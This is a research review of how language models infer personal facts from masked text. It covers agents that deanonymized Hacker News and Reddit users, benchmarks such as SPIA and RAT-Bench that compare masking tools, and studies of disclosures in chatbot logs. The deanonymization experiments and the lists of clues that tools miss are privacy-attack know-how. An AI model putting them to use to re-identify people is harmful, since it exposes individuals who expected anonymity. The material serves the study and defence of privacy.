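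GPT-4's figure of 85 per cent may not carry over to illness, because everyone has an age and lives somewhere, but most people don't have any particular illness. Suppose a model correctly flags 90 per cent of people with an illness from their comments, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. In a group of 1,000 people, 10 of whom are ill, it would flag 9 ill people and 99 healthy ones. Only about 8 per cent of the people it flagged would be ill. Protecting those 9 would mean removing the clues from their comments, while the 99 healthy people would need protection from a false claim.

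De-identified medical notes raise a different problem, because they usually still contain the diagnosis, which can help identify the patient. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) gives the example of children's cancer care, where a named specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment can together identify a patient even after the usual identifiers are removed. Safe Harbor doesn't list facilities separately. The paper argues that they belong under the last item on the list, which covers any other unique characteristic, but a tool that looks only for the named items could leave them in.

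### Putting a name back

The harm from an attribute often depends on whether a reader can connect it to someone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models could find the real people behind pseudonymous accounts. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so that they could check the model's answers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a description of each person based on what was left.

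The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338, or 67 per cent. It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise almost always declined to answer, so about 90 per cent of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

In a second experiment, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 people's LinkedIn profiles to their accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They set the system to answer only when it was very confident, so that 99 per cent of its answers were correct. It found 45.1 per cent of the accounts. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1 per cent.

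A third experiment shows that small details can identify someone in combination. The researchers divided people's Reddit comments about films into two sets, as if each person had two accounts, and tried to match the sets using only the films and the writers' opinions of them. When 90 per cent of the system's proposed matches were correct, it matched 3.1 per cent of people who had mentioned just one film in both sets, but 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Film titles aren't on any of the lists of identifiers described earlier, and no single title identifies anyone.

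These tests were easier than most real attempts would be. People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and may write more freely about their work than people who are. Lermen and colleagues accept that they may have overestimated how many people an attacker could find. But they argue that wrong answers should be no more common in practice, because a careful system would give no answer when it had too little evidence.

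That argument is weaker when many of the people have no account to find. Everyone in the LinkedIn experiment had one. At the rates above, 1,000 searches would give 451 correct answers and about 5 wrong ones. If only 100 of the 1,000 people had an account and the number of wrong answers stayed the same, there would be 45 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, so the share of correct answers would fall from 99 to 90 per cent. It could fall further, because each of the other 900 searches could also pick a stranger.

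### Interviews that Presidio had masked

For the Hacker News tests, the researchers anonymized the accounts themselves. They also tested the agent on interviews with scientists about how they use AI, which the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. From 33 of these interviews, the agent proposed 11 names, and the researchers judged 9 to be correct. They couldn't be certain because they had no list of the participants.

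Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, used the same collection to compare ways of anonymizing text. They first ran an agent on all 1,250 interviews and kept the 53 for which they could verify that the agent had identified a particular person or small group, such as a paper's coauthors. They then anonymized those 53 in several ways and had agents built on three newer models try to identify the people again.

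The next table shows how many of the 53 people each agent still found. The last column measures how useful the text remained for research, as the share of 4,758 pairs that another model could still recover. Each pair consists of a fact about a speaker and a point that speaker made.

| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
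| Rewriting by a language model, short prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Rewriting by a language model, detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| Repeated rewriting to prevent inference | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight fixed attributes | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, with attributes chosen for each interview | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

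Presidio left between half and three quarters of the 53 people identifiable. Li and colleagues chose those 53 because they were identifiable in the first place, so the result doesn't mean that an agent could identify half of all interviewees after masking. Presidio's failures come to between 2 and 3 per cent of all 1,250 interviews, which may still be unacceptable to an organisation that has promised its interviewees anonymity.

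The detailed rewriting prompt told the model what to change and what to preserve, yet agents found about twice as many people after it as after the short prompt. The detailed prompt also kept more of the information, which probably explains the difference, since the details that interest a researcher are often the ones that identify the speaker.

AURA, Li and colleagues' own method, uses a language model to find risky details and rewrites only those passages. Both AURA rows in the table are for versions built on GPT-4.1. When AURA looked only for the eight attributes from the Reddit experiment, the three agents made a total of 32 successful identifications. When it could also add attributes specific to each interview, the total fell to 10, and the text kept almost as much information.

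The comparison favours a flexible list over a fixed one, even when a language model does the searching. But AURA has no formal guarantee, and the researchers warn that a stronger agent might find people these three missed. Only one method in the table stopped all three agents, leaving none of the 4,758 combinations recoverable. It replaced words at random under a strict mathematical privacy rule.

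## Benchmarks that compare masking with what can still be inferred

Developers usually judge a masking tool by its span recall, the share of annotated identifier spans it masks. Two 2026 benchmarks compare this kind of score with what a language model can still infer from the masked text. SPIA, published in April, counts the facts the model can infer about each person. RAT-Bench, published in February, estimates how often the model could pick the right person out of the US population.

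### Full recall with most of the facts left in

Suppose four of the sentences about Dana make up a short document: "Call Dana Whitfield on 0113 496 0182. Dana Whitfield has bipolar disorder. She is three months behind on her mortgage. Her ex-wife kept the flat." Annotators mark the name (twice) and the phone number as identifier spans. A tool that masks all three spans has a recall of 100 per cent.

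A reader of the original can learn seven things about Dana: her name, phone number, sex, illness, debt, divorce, and that she is gay or bisexual. Masking hides only her name and phone number, so it protects two of the seven facts, or 29 per cent. Recall doesn't reflect this because it measures the share of annotator-marked spans that were masked, so a fact without a marked span can't lower it.

Pilán and colleagues use a stricter version of recall, which counts an identifier as protected only if the tool masks every mention of it. In one RAT-Bench text, a tool called GliNER masked the name John Barker the first time but left it in the next line. That name would score half under ordinary recall and zero under the stricter version, though the stricter version still applies only to marked spans.

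Recall also gives every identifier equal weight, which is Krčo and colleagues' main objection. Suppose a text gives an American's sex, state, marital status, employment status and date of birth. If one tool masks everything except the sex and another masks everything except the date of birth, both have a recall of 80 per cent. But about 165 million Americans share the person's sex, while only around 11,000 share a full date of birth.

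A tool sometimes masks part of a phrase but leaves the revealing part. In another RAT-Bench text, someone says "I work in personal care and service occupations, specifically as a gaming services worker." Azure masked "work" and "worker" and left the rest, so the occupation is still obvious.

### How SPIA scores protection

Oh and colleagues built SPIA from 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 531 synthetic online posts. The 675 documents contain 7,040 recorded facts about 1,712 people. The judgments average about 3,900 characters and mention about four people each, while the posts average about 260 characters and mention about two.

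The facts belong to 15 categories. Five are codes: identity numbers, driving licence numbers, passport numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. The other ten are name, sex, age, location, nationality, education, relationship status, occupation, the organisation a person belongs to, and their position in it.

For the experiments, Oh and colleagues used all the judgments and 151 of the posts, which people had annotated without help from a model. After a tool has masked a document, the attacker model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, lists everyone it can find and guesses facts about each person. A second model, GPT-4.1 Mini, matches these people to the annotators' list and scores the guesses. A correct guess scores 1, and a less precise one, such as "California" for someone who lives in Los Angeles, scores 0.5. Anyone the attacker doesn't find counts as fully protected.

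Let Oᵢ be the number of facts recorded about person i, and Aᵢ the attacker's score for that person. With N people in a document, the collective protection rate is

CPR = 1 − (A₁ + … + A_N) / (O₁ + … + O_N),

and the individual protection rate is the average of each person's own rate:

IPR = [(1 − A₁/O₁) + … + (1 − A_N/O_N)] / N.

Both run from 0, when the attacker recovers everything, to 1, when it recovers nothing.

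Suppose a document gives six facts about one person and two about another, and the attacker recovers three of the six and both of the two. The collective rate is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. The individual rate is the average of the first person's rate, 0.5, and the second person's, 0, which is 0.25. It is lower than the collective rate because it weights both people equally, although the document gives fewer facts about the second.

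### Court judgments without the names

Among other tools, Oh and colleagues tested an NER model that Pilán and colleagues had designed for this kind of judgment. Oh and colleagues retrained it without the test documents, so it couldn't have learned the answers. The retrained model masked every mention of 99.7 per cent of the direct identifiers and 92.3 per cent of the quasi-identifiers, but the collective protection rate was only 0.330, which means the attacker could still infer two thirds of the facts.

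Even a protection rate of 0.330 overstates what the masking achieved, because the attacker also makes mistakes on unmasked text. On the original judgments, it found about 97 per cent of the people and got about 91 per cent of the facts right for those it found. That would give a protection rate of roughly 0.12 with no masking.

The types of fact in the judgments explain much of the result. The largest groups are nationality, location and occupation. Only 366 of the 3,350 facts SPIA counts are names, and none are codes, so a tool could hide every name and still protect only about 11 per cent of the facts.

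An attacker can also infer many of the other facts from phrases that no tool recognises as personal. If a judgment describes someone as a lawyer practising in the Turkish city of Mersin, a tool may mask the name, the profession and the city. But it will probably leave a phrase such as "representing the applicant", which suggests that the person is a lawyer. Turkish lawyers need a law degree, so the attacker can infer the person's education as well.

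Masking changes which facts are most exposed. On the original judgments, the attacker did worse on facts that annotators had rated as hard to infer. After masking with three of the four methods, it recovered the hardest facts at least as often as the easier ones. The online posts didn't show this pattern. Their harder clues are often short and explicit, such as the hashtag "#ProfessorVibes", so a tool can remove one with a single edit.

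The next table compares the NER model with three methods that use a language model, here GPT-4.1. The redaction method gives the model a list of categories to remove. Paraphrasing is meant to disguise the writer's style. Adversarial anonymization has a model guess facts about a person and rewrite the clues behind its guesses, here three times.

| Method | Direct identifiers masked, judgments | Collective protection rate, judgments | Collective protection rate, posts |
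|---|---|---|---|
| NER model | 99.7% | 0.330 | 0.597 |
| Redaction from a list | 100% | 0.674 | 0.799 |
| Paraphrasing | 35.3% | 0.137 | 0.130 |
| Adversarial anonymization | 100% | 0.359 | 0.870 |

According to the judgments, three of the methods masked direct identifiers almost equally well, but redaction protected about twice as many facts as the other two. It also damaged the text most, scoring 0.754 on a combined measure of readability, preserved meaning and overlap with the original, compared with 0.857 for adversarial anonymization and 0.874 for the NER model.

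Oh and colleagues tested each of the language-model methods with six models, for a total of 19 configurations including the NER model. They report that span scores exceeded inference scores by between 0.10 and 0.61, with the largest gap for the NER model on judgments. Some individual results had smaller gaps. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased the posts, the average span score was 0.19 and the average inference score was 0.14. The two scores were close because paraphrasing left most of the identifiers in place.

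### People who aren't the main subject

Adversarial anonymization protects one person at a time. Oh and colleagues applied it to protect the applicant (the person who brought the case) in each judgment and the author of each post. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing the rewriting, the protection rate in the judgments was 0.472 for applicants but 0.362 for everyone. Since "everyone" includes the applicants, the difference between applicants and other people is probably larger than these 11 percentage points. Five of the six models protected applicants better than everyone as a group.

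Oh and colleagues attribute this to the focus on a single person. That is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because some methods without a target produced a similar difference. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, used a list to redact the judgments, the rate was 0.495 for applicants and 0.396 for everyone. Lawyers, judges and government agents may be harder to protect because a judgment has to describe what they did.

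In the posts, the pattern reversed, and adversarial anonymization protected people in general better than authors, by 5.8 to 9.4 points. The posts are short, and the people in them are often mentioned in the same phrase. For example, changing "Married life with Lisa" to "Life with others" hides both the author's marriage and Lisa's name.

Sentence E, "Her ex-wife kept the flat", has the same structure. Removing "ex-wife" to protect Dana would also protect the ex-wife. But in a longer document, a tool that protected only Dana could leave a separate paragraph about the ex-wife untouched.

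Some exposed facts in SPIA matter more than others. For example, the attacker can infer that the president of a section of the court is a judge, which is public and harms nobody. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their rates give every category the same weight. A rate of 0.330 therefore means that a reader can recover most of the recorded facts, but it doesn't measure how many of those facts anyone would want to hide.

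### How RAT-Bench estimates the risk

RAT-Bench addresses the weighting problem by measuring how far the recovered facts narrow down the population. Krčo and colleagues started with records from a US Census Bureau survey, which describe real people without naming them, and used nine characteristics: state of residence, sex, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship.

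For each text, they drew five of the nine at random, then chose a record that those five would identify with an estimated probability above 90 per cent. They added an invented direct identifier that fitted the person, such as a name, address or card number. GPT-4.1 then wrote a medical appointment, a chat with an AI assistant or a work meeting in which all six details were mentioned.

The main test uses 100 people, with a text about each at three levels of difficulty. Krčo and colleagues call the levels easy, hard and implicit, and illustrate them with examples like these:

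| Detail | Standard mention (easy) | Non-standard mention (hard) | Implied (implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of residence | The speaker names California as their home | The speaker calls it "cali" | The speaker takes the BART to work |
| Marital status | The speaker uses the word "divorced" | The speaker is "not married any more" | The speaker mentions a break-up with Amy |
| Phone number | "305-555-0198" | "305 euhm 555 0198" | Not used |

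The reader has to know that BART is the rail network around San Francisco to recognize the implied mention of California. The implied texts contain no direct identifiers, because people don't normally hint at a phone number.

After a tool masks a text, GPT-4.1 tries to recover the details. If it recovers a direct identifier, the risk is 1. Otherwise, Krčo and colleagues estimate the probability that an attacker using the characteristics it guessed correctly would pick the right person out of the US population. They count the person as re-identified if this probability is above 0.2.

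That threshold is one in five, so a text fails if four or fewer Americans share the recovered characteristics. It corresponds to k-anonymity with k = 5, a standard the NHS in England has used for publishing health data.

Krčo and colleagues describe the threshold as lenient. They cite the UN's humanitarian office, which accepts a risk of 5 per cent or lower, equivalent to a group of at least 20. In their tests, changing the threshold had little effect on which tools did best.

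### Presidio, Azure and language models on RAT-Bench

The table shows the percentage of people the attacker re-identified, so lower is better. Two of the language-model tools use PII Purifier, a short prompt from Anthropic for replacing all personally identifying information. The other two use a prompt that lists the types of information to find, taken from Rescriber, a tool for chatbot users.

| Tool | Standard | Non-standard | Implied |
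|---|---|---|---|
| No anonymization | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1, PII Purifier prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PII Purifier prompt | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, Rescriber prompt | 45% | 76% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Rescriber prompt | 36% | 63% | 25% |

Presidio prevented 59 of 100 re-identifications when the details were in standard form, 21 of 98 when they were not, and 2 of 32 when they were implied. The last result is a difference of two people out of 100, which could easily be chance. Two tools left out of the table had re-identification rates of 33 and 37 per cent on the implied texts, slightly worse than no anonymization, although masking can't really have made the subjects easier to find.

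In texts with non-standard mentions, NER-based tools failed mostly because they missed direct identifiers. People in these texts read out phone numbers in words or spell their names letter by letter, and one gives an email address as "min.lee89 at g mail dot com". Language models usually caught such details, so the 58 per cent for GPT-4.1 probably comes mainly from characteristics such as occupation and marital status, which it often left in.

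Azure had the lowest rates for explicit mentions, but it deleted a lot of harmless text. It masked the word "patient" and turned "None for me!" into "N*** for me!", presumably because "one" is a number. GPT-4.1 with the PII Purifier prompt was nearly as effective on standard mentions and kept much more of the original wording.

Removing every direct identifier wouldn't have been enough to prevent re-identification. In a separate test, Krčo and colleagues used texts that contained no direct identifiers but stated all nine characteristics in standard form. After Presidio masked these texts, the attacker still re-identified 60 per cent of the people. The tools were reasonably good at masking dates of birth, but for most other characteristics they rarely stopped more than a fifth of the attacker's correct guesses.

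### Why the implied texts start at 32 per cent

Part of the drop from 98 per cent to 32 per cent for unmasked implied texts is due to the design, since these texts have no name or phone number that would count as re-identification on its own. The lower figure therefore doesn't by itself show that hints are fairly safe.

The rest is due to the attacker, GPT-4.1, which often failed to work out enough of each person's five characteristics from hints. Knowing all five would almost certainly have let it identify the person. A better attacker could therefore raise the 32 per cent without any change to the texts. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. Krčo and colleagues tried newer models, but GPT-5, for instance, often refused to guess.

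The more useful comparison is between the attacker's success rates at identifying people from hints, which were 32 per cent before masking and 30 per cent after masking with Presidio. Presidio prevented almost none of these identifications.

RAT-Bench is also narrower than a test of inference, because it measures whether the inferred attributes identify someone. An attacker might correctly infer that a person is divorced, unemployed and not a US citizen, but if thousands of people fit that description, the text counts as safe. In the terms used earlier, RAT-Bench measures identity disclosure, whereas SPIA comes closer to measuring attribute disclosure.

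### The same test in Malaysia

Krčo and colleagues found that Presidio did much worse outside English. On 50 texts with standard mentions, the re-identification rate was 48 per cent in English, 88 per cent in Spanish and 86 per cent in Chinese. Azure and GPT-4.1 did about equally well in all three.

*Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (Chew, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) extended RAT-Bench to Malaysia and added OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The texts were based on Malaysian census data and included local identifiers, such as tax and national pension fund numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 100 texts for each level of difficulty, in both Malaysian English and Malay, and also acted as the attacker.

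| Tool | English, standard | English, non-standard | English, implied | Malay, standard | Malay, non-standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anonymization | 100% | 91% | 35% | 100% | 96% |
| Presidio | 40% | 50% | 2% | 52% | 28% |
| Privacy Filter | 18% | 59% | 18% | 42% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, PII Purifier prompt | 21% | 24% | 7% | 20% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Rescriber prompt | 21% | 31% | 1% | 8% | 37% |

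Privacy Filter had the lowest rate of any tool for standard mentions in English. It has no label for occupation, race or marital status, so it probably did well by masking direct identifiers and dates of birth, which narrow down the population more than most details. But its rate more than tripled when people gave the same details in a non-standard form, and it reached 83 per cent in Malay. OpenAI had reported that the model found 98 per cent of the labelled items in the company's main test.

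Presidio's 28 per cent in Malay overstates its performance. Chew and colleagues compared each masked text with the original using BLEU, a measure of shared wording that is 1 when the two are identical. Presidio scored 0.17 on the Malay texts, so it had destroyed most of the text. In one example it removed large parts of a harmless conversation but left in the person's pension fund number.

The most surprising result is Presidio's 2 per cent on implied mentions in English, since it had barely helped with the American ones. One likely reason is that the prompt for writing the texts suggested implying someone's state by mentioning a town such as Ipoh or Alor Setar. Presidio has a label for places, but none for clues such as taking a particular train to work. NER can therefore block an inference when the clue is a name. Privacy Filter's address label covers only places linked to a private person,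 which may be why it left more of these clues in.

Chew and colleagues also had to make the texts with implied details easier, because the attacker identified only 5 per cent of people from the first versions. They strengthened the clues by hand in 61 of the 100 texts, which raised the figure to 35 per cent. They didn't do this for the Malay texts, where the figure was 7 per cent, and left those results out of their main comparison. The baseline for implied details therefore depends heavily on how strong the writer makes the clues.

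### Invented conversations and model judges

The court judgments in SPIA are the only real documents in these benchmarks. Language models wrote the rest, and they don't always write what a person would say. The subject of one RAT-Bench medical transcript was born on 26 November 2025, which would make him about three months old when the benchmark appeared, but he tells the doctor that he rides his bike with friends and finds school tests stressful. In another transcript, a doctor asks for the last four digits of a patient's social security number and the patient gives all nine.

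Odd conversations can still test whether a tool finds a social security number, but they are less informative about hints, because real people aren't told to imply exactly five characteristics. In both RAT-Bench and the Malaysian extension, the model that wrote the hints also tried to decode them, and it may recognise its own hints more easily than hints written by a person.

SPIA also uses a model to mark the attacker's answers. People checked the marking when Oh and colleagues first tested the method on unmasked text. In the main experiments, a person intervened only if the model failed to return a usable mark. To check whether the choice of attacker mattered, Oh and colleagues repeated the attacks with GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The anonymization methods ranked in almost the same order under all three attackers, with correlations of at least 0.98, so the rankings are more reliable than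 any single protection rate.

### No score for illness, sexuality or debt

Neither SPIA's 15 categories nor RAT-Bench's nine characteristics include illness, sexual orientation or debt. The Malaysian extension uses the same nine types of characteristic as RAT-Bench, with small adaptations. Race is the only special category in European law that any of the three benchmarks scores directly.

For the short document about Dana, SPIA would count four facts: her name, phone number, sex and divorce. A tool that masked only the name and number would get a protection rate of 0.5. If it also deleted "has bipolar disorder" and the sentence about the mortgage, the rate would still be 0.5, provided the attacker could tell from "her ex-wife" that Dana was a divorced woman.

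Some of the tools were designed to hide such information. The redaction list in SPIA includes diagnoses, and the Rescriber prompt covers health, finances and sexual orientation. Neither benchmark credits the tools for finding it. A tool that masks an illness may even score lower on text quality, because those measures compare its output with the original and penalize missing words.

RAT-Bench's medical transcripts contain plenty of health information, such as one patient's headaches four or five times a week and another's dizziness on standing up. The attacker isn't asked about these symptoms, so a masked transcript can count as a complete success with every symptom still in it. That is reasonable if nobody can tell who the patient is. But if the name has to stay, as in a reference about Dana, RAT-Bench would count the text as re-identified whatever else the writer removed. A reference that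 mentions the oncology unit would therefore get the same score as one that doesn't.

Oh and colleagues suggest that extending SPIA to clinical notes would mean adopting HIPAA's categories of health information. If those categories are the Safe Harbor list, the extended benchmark would add medical record and health plan numbers, but it wouldn't measure whether a reader could infer the patient's diagnosis.

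## What studies of real chatbot conversations found

The experiments and benchmarks above used text that researchers had chosen or generated because it contained clues about someone. Three other studies measured how often people reveal personal information when they use chatbots for their own purposes. Their headline figures range from 8 per cent to over 70 per cent, depending on what the researchers counted.

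### WildChat after Presidio

WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its creators gave people free access to the models in exchange for permission to share what they typed, then used Presidio to remove PII before publishing the conversations.

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a second PII detector, Azure's, on a sample of about 5,000 cleaned English conversations, with no more than one per internet address. It found PII in over 70 per cent of them. The researchers say Presidio often misses PII that isn't in a standard format.

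Most of what Azure found was names of people and organisations. It found a person's name in 89 per cent of requests for stories, where the people may be invented. It also made mistakes with computer code, such as labelling "object.id" as a web address. The 70 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the users had exposed themselves.

Some of the rarer labels were even less reliable. Mireshghallah and colleagues discarded Azure's passport label because of its errors, although one of the numbers it marked was a passport number. They kept Azure's label for international bank account numbers, although it never marked a real one, because most of the strings it marked were access keys for online services, which are also worth hiding.

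Names also appeared in requests where people might not think about privacy. Azure detected a person's name in 48 per cent of translation requests and 16 per cent of code-editing requests. People also pasted in private emails and messages. In one work message, Azure detected the first names but missed the price the two sides had just agreed.

### Sensitive topics in the same conversations

The researchers then had GPT-4 label any conversations that covered sensitive topics, such as healthcare, personal relationships and sexual content. They checked 20 of the conversations labelled with each topic. After they dropped one unreliable topic, the labels were right 87 per cent of the time on average. They didn't check the unlabelled conversations, so it isn't known how many sensitive ones GPT-4 missed.

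Almost 15 per cent of the conversations mentioned a sensitive topic outside PII, such as sexual preferences or drug use. It isn't clear how Mireshghallah and colleagues counted these, because in their breakdown by topic, academic matters such as homework account for 29.9 per cent on their own. They describe the breakdown as shares of conversations, but the eleven figures add up to 99.9 per cent, so they may be shares of all the labels GPT-4 assigned.

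The next table shows eight of the eleven topics and how often Azure found the two commonest types of PII in them.

| Topic | Share in the breakdown | A person's name found | An organisation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 4.1% | 28% | 28% |
| Financial and corporate | 7.2% | 38% | 72% |
| Emotions and mental health | 2.0% | 68% | 38% |
| Personal relationships | 3.3% | 72% | 44% |
| Politics and religion | 0.7% | 86% | 54% |
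| Sexual and erotic | 6.3% | 82% | 40% |
| Hobbies and habits | 8.7% | 55% | 54% |
| Fandom (fans' discussions and stories) | 14.0% | 88% | 54% |

Mireshghallah and colleagues conclude that for many topics, including fandom and hobbies, PII detectors flag "at best a minority" of conversations. That is hard to reconcile with the 88 per cent figure for names in fandom. The percentages for names and organisations may cover only conversations in which Azure detected PII, but the researchers don't say.

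If 28 per cent of the healthcare conversations contained a person's name and 28 per cent an organisation, then at least 44 per cent contained neither, since the two groups together make up at most 56 per cent. A reviewer who relied on these two labels to find health information would have missed those conversations.

The other topics have higher figures, but a name isn't necessarily the sensitive part of a conversation. A request for an erotic story, for example, is sensitive because of what it suggests about the user's tastes.

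Azure found nothing in one conversation where the user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of "cannamilk" for microdosing (taking very small doses). The question comes close to stating that the person uses cannabis.

A question can raise a sensitive topic without making a claim about anyone. GPT-4 also assigned the healthcare label to a question about the minimum age for taking steroids in Estonia. The user might have been planning to take steroids, worrying about a son or writing an essay. The 15 per cent therefore measures how often such topics come up, which is probably more often than people reveal something sensitive about themselves.

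WildChat may also contain more sensitive material than ordinary chatbot use because, as Mireshghallah and colleagues point out, people may have chosen a free service that needed no account to hide what they were doing. A few heavy users also had a large effect on the mix of tasks. Story writing was the most common task in a random sample of WildChat, but not in the sample limited to one conversation per IP address.

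### Donated ChatGPT histories

Zaman and Garimella used complete ChatGPT histories that people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had agreed to donate for payment. The donors also reported their age, gender and country in a survey, so the researchers could check what a model inferred about them, which WildChat doesn't allow. The donors came from a website for paid online tasks and were younger, more comfortable with technology and more fluent in English than most people in their countries.

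The researchers first used Llama 3.3 70B, a free model from Meta, to look for personal information in all 1,242,109 messages. It flagged 428,865, or 34.5 per cent. It then gave each flagged message one of 20 labels, some of which are shown below. The message counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Label | Share of flagged messages | Approximate number of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.14% | 108,000 |
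| Lifestyle and habits | 18.70% | 80,000 |
| Wealth and salary | 5.88% | 25,000 |
| Physical health | 3.87% | 17,000 |
| Religion | 2.98% | 13,000 |
| Personal identifiers | 2.00% | 8,600 |
| Political views | 1.50% | 6,400 |
| Mental health | 1.42% | 6,100 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.11% | 470 |

Messages with a health label outnumbered those with the personal identifier label by more than two to one. The comparison is rough because each message could have only one label, so a message containing both a name and an illness would count under only one.

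Because of the same rule, the 0.11 per cent figure for sexual orientation is a poor measure of how often people imply their orientation. Explicit statements about it are clearly rare, at about 4 in every 10,000 messages. But if a woman told ChatGPT that her ex-wife had kept the flat, the model would probably choose the label for family life.

The overall figure of 34.5 per cent depends on a broad definition of personal information. Under the labelling instructions, the model had to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise. A woman who asked about the side effects of chemotherapy without mentioning that her father was the patient would count as disclosing her own illness. One message labelled as lifestyle was about blocking adverts in a web browser.

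It also isn't clear which instructions produced the figure. According to the paper's methods, a separate filter chose the messages to label, following instructions to flag messages in which people describe their own age, gender, family role, religion or background. But the labels for age, gender, family life, religion and ethnicity together cover only 11 per cent of the flagged messages. Either the filter flagged far more than it was instructed to, or the count came from somewhere else.

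### Country, gender and age after filtering

For the second part of the study, Zaman and Garimella removed the messages the filter had flagged and dropped users with very short histories, which left 1,057. They gave Llama what remained of each history and asked it for the user's country, gender and age bracket.

The researchers scored the answers with weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each group, such as women or Nigerians, in proportion to group size. They compared Llama with two simpler methods, one that always gave the most common answer and a statistical classifier that used word frequencies, writing style and topics. The last two columns show plain accuracy, the share of users for whom the answer was right.

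| | Most common answer, F1 | Classifier, F1 | Llama, F1 | Most common answer, accuracy | Llama, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 43% | 81% |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 66% | 76% |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 40% | 52% |

Country is the strongest result, though the F1 score of 0.86 slightly overstates it. Many of Llama's wrong answers were countries outside the study, mainly the United States. Those answers lower the accuracy but not the precision for any of the four countries in the F1 score.

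Two thirds of the users were men, so a program that always answered "male" would be right about gender 66 per cent of the time, only ten percentage points below Llama. For age, Llama barely did better than the statistical classifier.

From only the first 5 per cent of each user's history, Llama correctly guessed gender for 73 per cent of users and country for 59 per cent. The rest of the history added little for gender but raised the figure for country by 22 points.

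A smaller group of 212 Indian users also shared their searches and YouTube histories, and the researchers had Llama infer their religion too. It scored 0.71 from ChatGPT conversations and 0.83 from YouTube searches, some of which were for particular prayers. The researchers don't report the score from always giving the most common answer. If four fifths of the group were Hindu, as in India overall, always answering "Hindu" would also score about 0.71. The ChatGPT result may therefore be little evidence that the model could recognise anyone's religion.

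### Whether the filter removed enough

These results depend on the filtering, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it removed place names. The introduction and discussion say that NER removed named entities before the test, but the methods section says that NER was used only to count disclosures and that the filter alone decided which messages to remove. If the methods section is right, a question such as "Where can I renew my licence in Lagos?" stayed in the history, because the user doesn't describe herself in it.

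NER would still have left some obvious clues in place. The software processed only English messages, so it wouldn't have removed the names of Brazilian cities from messages in Portuguese. Its entity types didn't include sums of money, so references to rupees or naira would have stayed.

Portuguese makes the Brazilian users easy to identify, since people in the other three countries rarely use it. But it can't explain the whole result, because Llama was right about 690 of the 852 users from India, Nigeria and Pakistan, which is also 81 per cent. Oddly, its accuracy for Brazilians fell from 94 per cent with a quarter of their history to 81 per cent with all of it.

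Another concern is that Llama was both the filter and the attacker. The filter classified each message separately, while the attacker could combine clues from the whole history. Zaman and Garimella present using the same model for both as an advantage, because the attacker had no knowledge that the filter lacked. The filter could also miss self-descriptions, and the researchers don't report how many it missed. If someone describes herself as a mother in 20 messages, a filter that catches 95 per cent of them would still leave one, which might be enough for the attack to succeed.

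The study also has no scores for unfiltered histories, so it can't show how much the filter helped. It does show that a lot can still be inferred about people after the messages in which they describe themselves are removed. The laboratory tests in which researchers definitely masked names and places are better evidence about masking than this study.

### Women read as men

Llama correctly identified the gender of 89 per cent of the 697 men but only 50 per cent of the 360 women. It classified 165 women as men and 56 men as women. Most of its other errors about women were answers that the researchers couldn't use. When given the full history, it placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

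Zaman and Garimella studied 600 of the explanations Llama gave with its answers and found four recurring assumptions. Llama associated programming and finance with men, technical skill with Western countries, fluent English with the United States, and modern software with youth. A language model's explanation doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, but Llama's errors fit these assumptions well.

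Llama placed only 53 per cent of Pakistanis and 75 per cent of Nigerians in the right country. It cannot have mistaken all the others for Americans or Britons, as the paper's introduction says it did, because it got 140 people from these two countries wrong and answered "United States" or "United Kingdom" only 113 times in the whole study. Its precision for India suggests that it also wrongly placed about 60 people there, some of whom may have been Pakistani.

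As in Dana's case, an inferred claim can harm someone even if it's false. Suppose a 47-year-old engineer in Lagos, Nigeria, asks questions about Linux, and a company infers from them that she is a young man in the United States. If the company uses this profile to choose who sees an advert for a local women's engineering programme, she won't see it. Zaman and Garimella worry about similar effects on credit, jobs and housing, though they didn't measure any.

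Masking wouldn't protect the engineer. It might even make the mistake more likely by removing her first name, which could have indicated that she was a woman.

### Conversations that people shared by link

ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot let users create a public link to a conversation. Many people didn't realise that search engines could list these links. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) collected such conversations in August 2025. They analysed 100,342 of them and found private information in 8,131 (8.1 per cent).

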